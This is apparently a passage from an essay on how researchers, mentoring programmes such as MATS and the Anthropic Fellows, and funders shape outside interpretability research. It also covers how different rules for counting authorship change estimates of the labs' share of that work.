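Author lists show researchers moving between organisations, which publication counts miss. Hoagy Cunningham was first author on the outside paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023, and by 21 May 2024 he was listed as an Anthropic author on Templeton and colleagues' study. A citation database would record a company building on outsiders' work, but Cunningham was also continuing his own. Callum McDougall is on the same Anthropic list, and in 2025 he was first author on Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2. Hiring can therefore also carry knowledge between competing labs.

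Nanda worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, before becoming independent and then joining Google DeepMind. A tally by employer would credit his 2022 problem list to an unaffiliated researcher and his 2024 list to Google, though he wrote both.

People also move from training with lab employees to working outside the labs. Several of the outside organisations with the most distinctive research programmes grew out of MATS, a scheme in which lab employees teach. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Marius Hobbhahn took part in the winter of 2022–23 with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as his mentor. He went on to run Apollo Research, where parameter decomposition began, and says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS alumni also co-founded Timaeus, the nonprofit behind developmental interpretability,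 and MATS credits a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort with co-founding Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Hiring makes it hard to measure how often labs adopt outside ideas. If a doctoral student joins Anthropic and keeps using her own method, the company has adopted an outside idea, but she has no reason to announce it. If she had stayed at her university, the company might have used the method and cited her, or ignored it. If it would have ignored the method, the idea reached the lab only because the company hired her.

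### How mentoring programmes choose projects

Most outsiders who work with lab staff do so through MATS or the Anthropic Fellows programme. Both cover more than interpretability, although *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of that cohort's presentations featured it.

At MATS, applicants join a "stream", which MATS's *Summer 2026* describes as scholars and mentors working on a shared research agenda. *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants, says that most fellows define an independent project with their mentor in the first weeks. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and also from nonprofits, start-ups and the British government's AI Security Institute.

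The Anthropic programme started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic said its mentors would lead the projects. Its latest announcement describes a looser arrangement, in which mentors "pitch" ideas and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Anthropic does not formally employ the fellows. It says elsewhere that they mostly use open models and public APIs, on projects that match its research priorities.

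| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks; about three-quarters stay on for 6 to 12 months | 4 months |
| Computing budget | $12,000 | About $15,000 a month |
| Mentors | Staff of labs, nonprofits, start-ups and government bodies | Anthropic staff |
| Participants so far | 446 | More than 200 |
| Output | More than 150 papers | More than 65% of fellows have published |
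| Later work | About 80% in AI safety or security | More than 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

Both organisations are reporting their own success, and neither has a comparison group of similar people whom it turned away. Anthropic gave a higher figure on an earlier page, where it reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The programme has grown quickly, so the figure may have dropped only because recent fellows haven't had time to publish. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* is more specific about quality. Of the scholars who stayed on that spring, 75% published something, which could be a forum post or code, and 57% of those, or about 43% of the whole group, had work accepted at a conference.

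Anthropic's hiring figure is the most relevant. If more than a third of past fellows join the company's staff, the programme is partly a way to recruit staff. A fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to pick a question that Anthropic cares about, even if nobody tells her to. In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, which drew 123 replies, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, so it probably over-represents people who did well.

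Nanda's stream shows how a lab employee can influence outside work. Under his 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, each applicant spends about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. Around 32 people then join a five-week online phase that ends with a research sprint in pairs. About eight of them continue to a 12-week phase in which each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

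Two scholars working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks put in 960 hours, and their meetings with Nanda take 18. Measured in hours, the scholars do almost all the work, but one suggestion in the first meeting could determine how they spend the rest of their time. Nanda sees his job as lending them his "research taste", which includes choosing a good problem, designing a clean experiment and recognising a dead end.

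He recommends a long list of problems and prefers applications that match his interests. In the same call, written in the summer of 2025, he says he has become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering networks and wants practical uses instead. His team at Google DeepMind announced much the same change that December. Scholars in his stream could therefore have been working in the lab's new direction before the lab announced it. Someone comparing publication dates might conclude that these outsiders had anticipated Google, when they had been following its team leader.

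Outside researchers can also influence the labs. Nanda says that his ideal application teaches him something new, and that his scholars' work on refusal inspired projects at several frontier labs, including a Meta paper on how to fix the weakness. A mentor who spends years reading outsiders' proposals will probably take some of their ideas back to his team. Papers rarely show which of them had an idea first, because their contribution lists usually cover who ran the experiments and who wrote the text, but seldom who said what in a meeting.

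Anthropic's Fellows programme makes independent research even harder to separate from lab research. The Fellows' post in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* appeared among the notes of Anthropic's own team, and Nick Turner of that team edited it, so a reader could reasonably count the post as either.

### Who pays

No published data seem to show who funds unaffiliated interpretability research. The outside projects described earlier suggest a mix of charitable grants and computing time from cloud companies. Open Philanthropy supported both *SAEBench* and Neuronpedia.

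A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that researchers who can't fund themselves have to fit their plans to whoever will support them, and that larger funders often back small organisations. This is one person's opinion, but the same few donors do appear repeatedly. Donors, rather than the labs or the researchers themselves, may be determining what independent researchers work on.

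Some university work also receives company support. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements. Only three papers in their collection included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. An acknowledgement might refer to a grant, donated equipment or a helpful conversation, and these would affect a project's independence very differently.

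### Three papers, three totals

Three well-known papers, on sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the refusal direction, show how much mentoring matters to the overall comparison. People often cite all three as outside work. Under the wide definition, a paper counts as outside if its lead author does not work for a frontier lab. Under the strict definition, no author or supervisor may work for one. A third rule, close to the one Aitken's team used, is based only on the affiliations printed on the paper and excludes it if any is a frontier lab.

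| Paper | Lab staff among authors | Wide: lead author | Printed affiliations | Strict: authors and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | 0 of 5 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024 | 1 of 3 | Outside | Outside | Lab |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | 2 of 7 | Outside | Lab | Lab |
| Papers that count as outside | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nanda worked at Google DeepMind but printed no affiliation on the transcoder paper, so it counts as independent only if we go by printed affiliations. The refusal paper has an author at Anthropic as well, so it fails even that test. Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder paper is the only one that passes all three tests. MATS lists it as the work of one of its fellows, but none of its authors was at a frontier lab when it came out.

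Strauss and colleagues use a method that avoids an all-or-nothing choice. They divide each paper among institutions according to the number of authors from each. Applied to the true employers of these authors, the labs' share is

$$\frac{0}{5} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.62$$

and outsiders get the remaining 2.38 of the three papers. This is more informative than a label, but it assumes that every author contributed equally. Someone who thinks that the supervisor's choice of problem was decisive would give the labs more, and someone who thinks that the experiments were would give them less.

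The counting rule matters just as much in large samples. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds that 27.65% of papers had at least one author from industry, but only 2.68% had only industry authors. Industry's share is therefore about ten times larger if joint papers are included. Counting by first author would favour outsiders, since *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that academics were usually listed first on joint papers at two leading AI conferences, and concludes that academia is still the main driver of writing papers. First authors usually do most of the work, but author order doesn't show who thought of the question.

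The wide definition is better for asking whether the field depends on work by people the labs don't employ, and all three papers count as evidence that it does. The strict definition is better for asking whether good ideas arise without the labs' involvement, but it goes too far in giving the labs full credit for a paper that two students wrote with charitable money and a university's computers. The choice is becoming more important because nearly everything that participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme publish is outside work by the wide definition and lab work by the strict one, and the programme grew from a pilot of at most 15 people to more than 200 participants in under two years.
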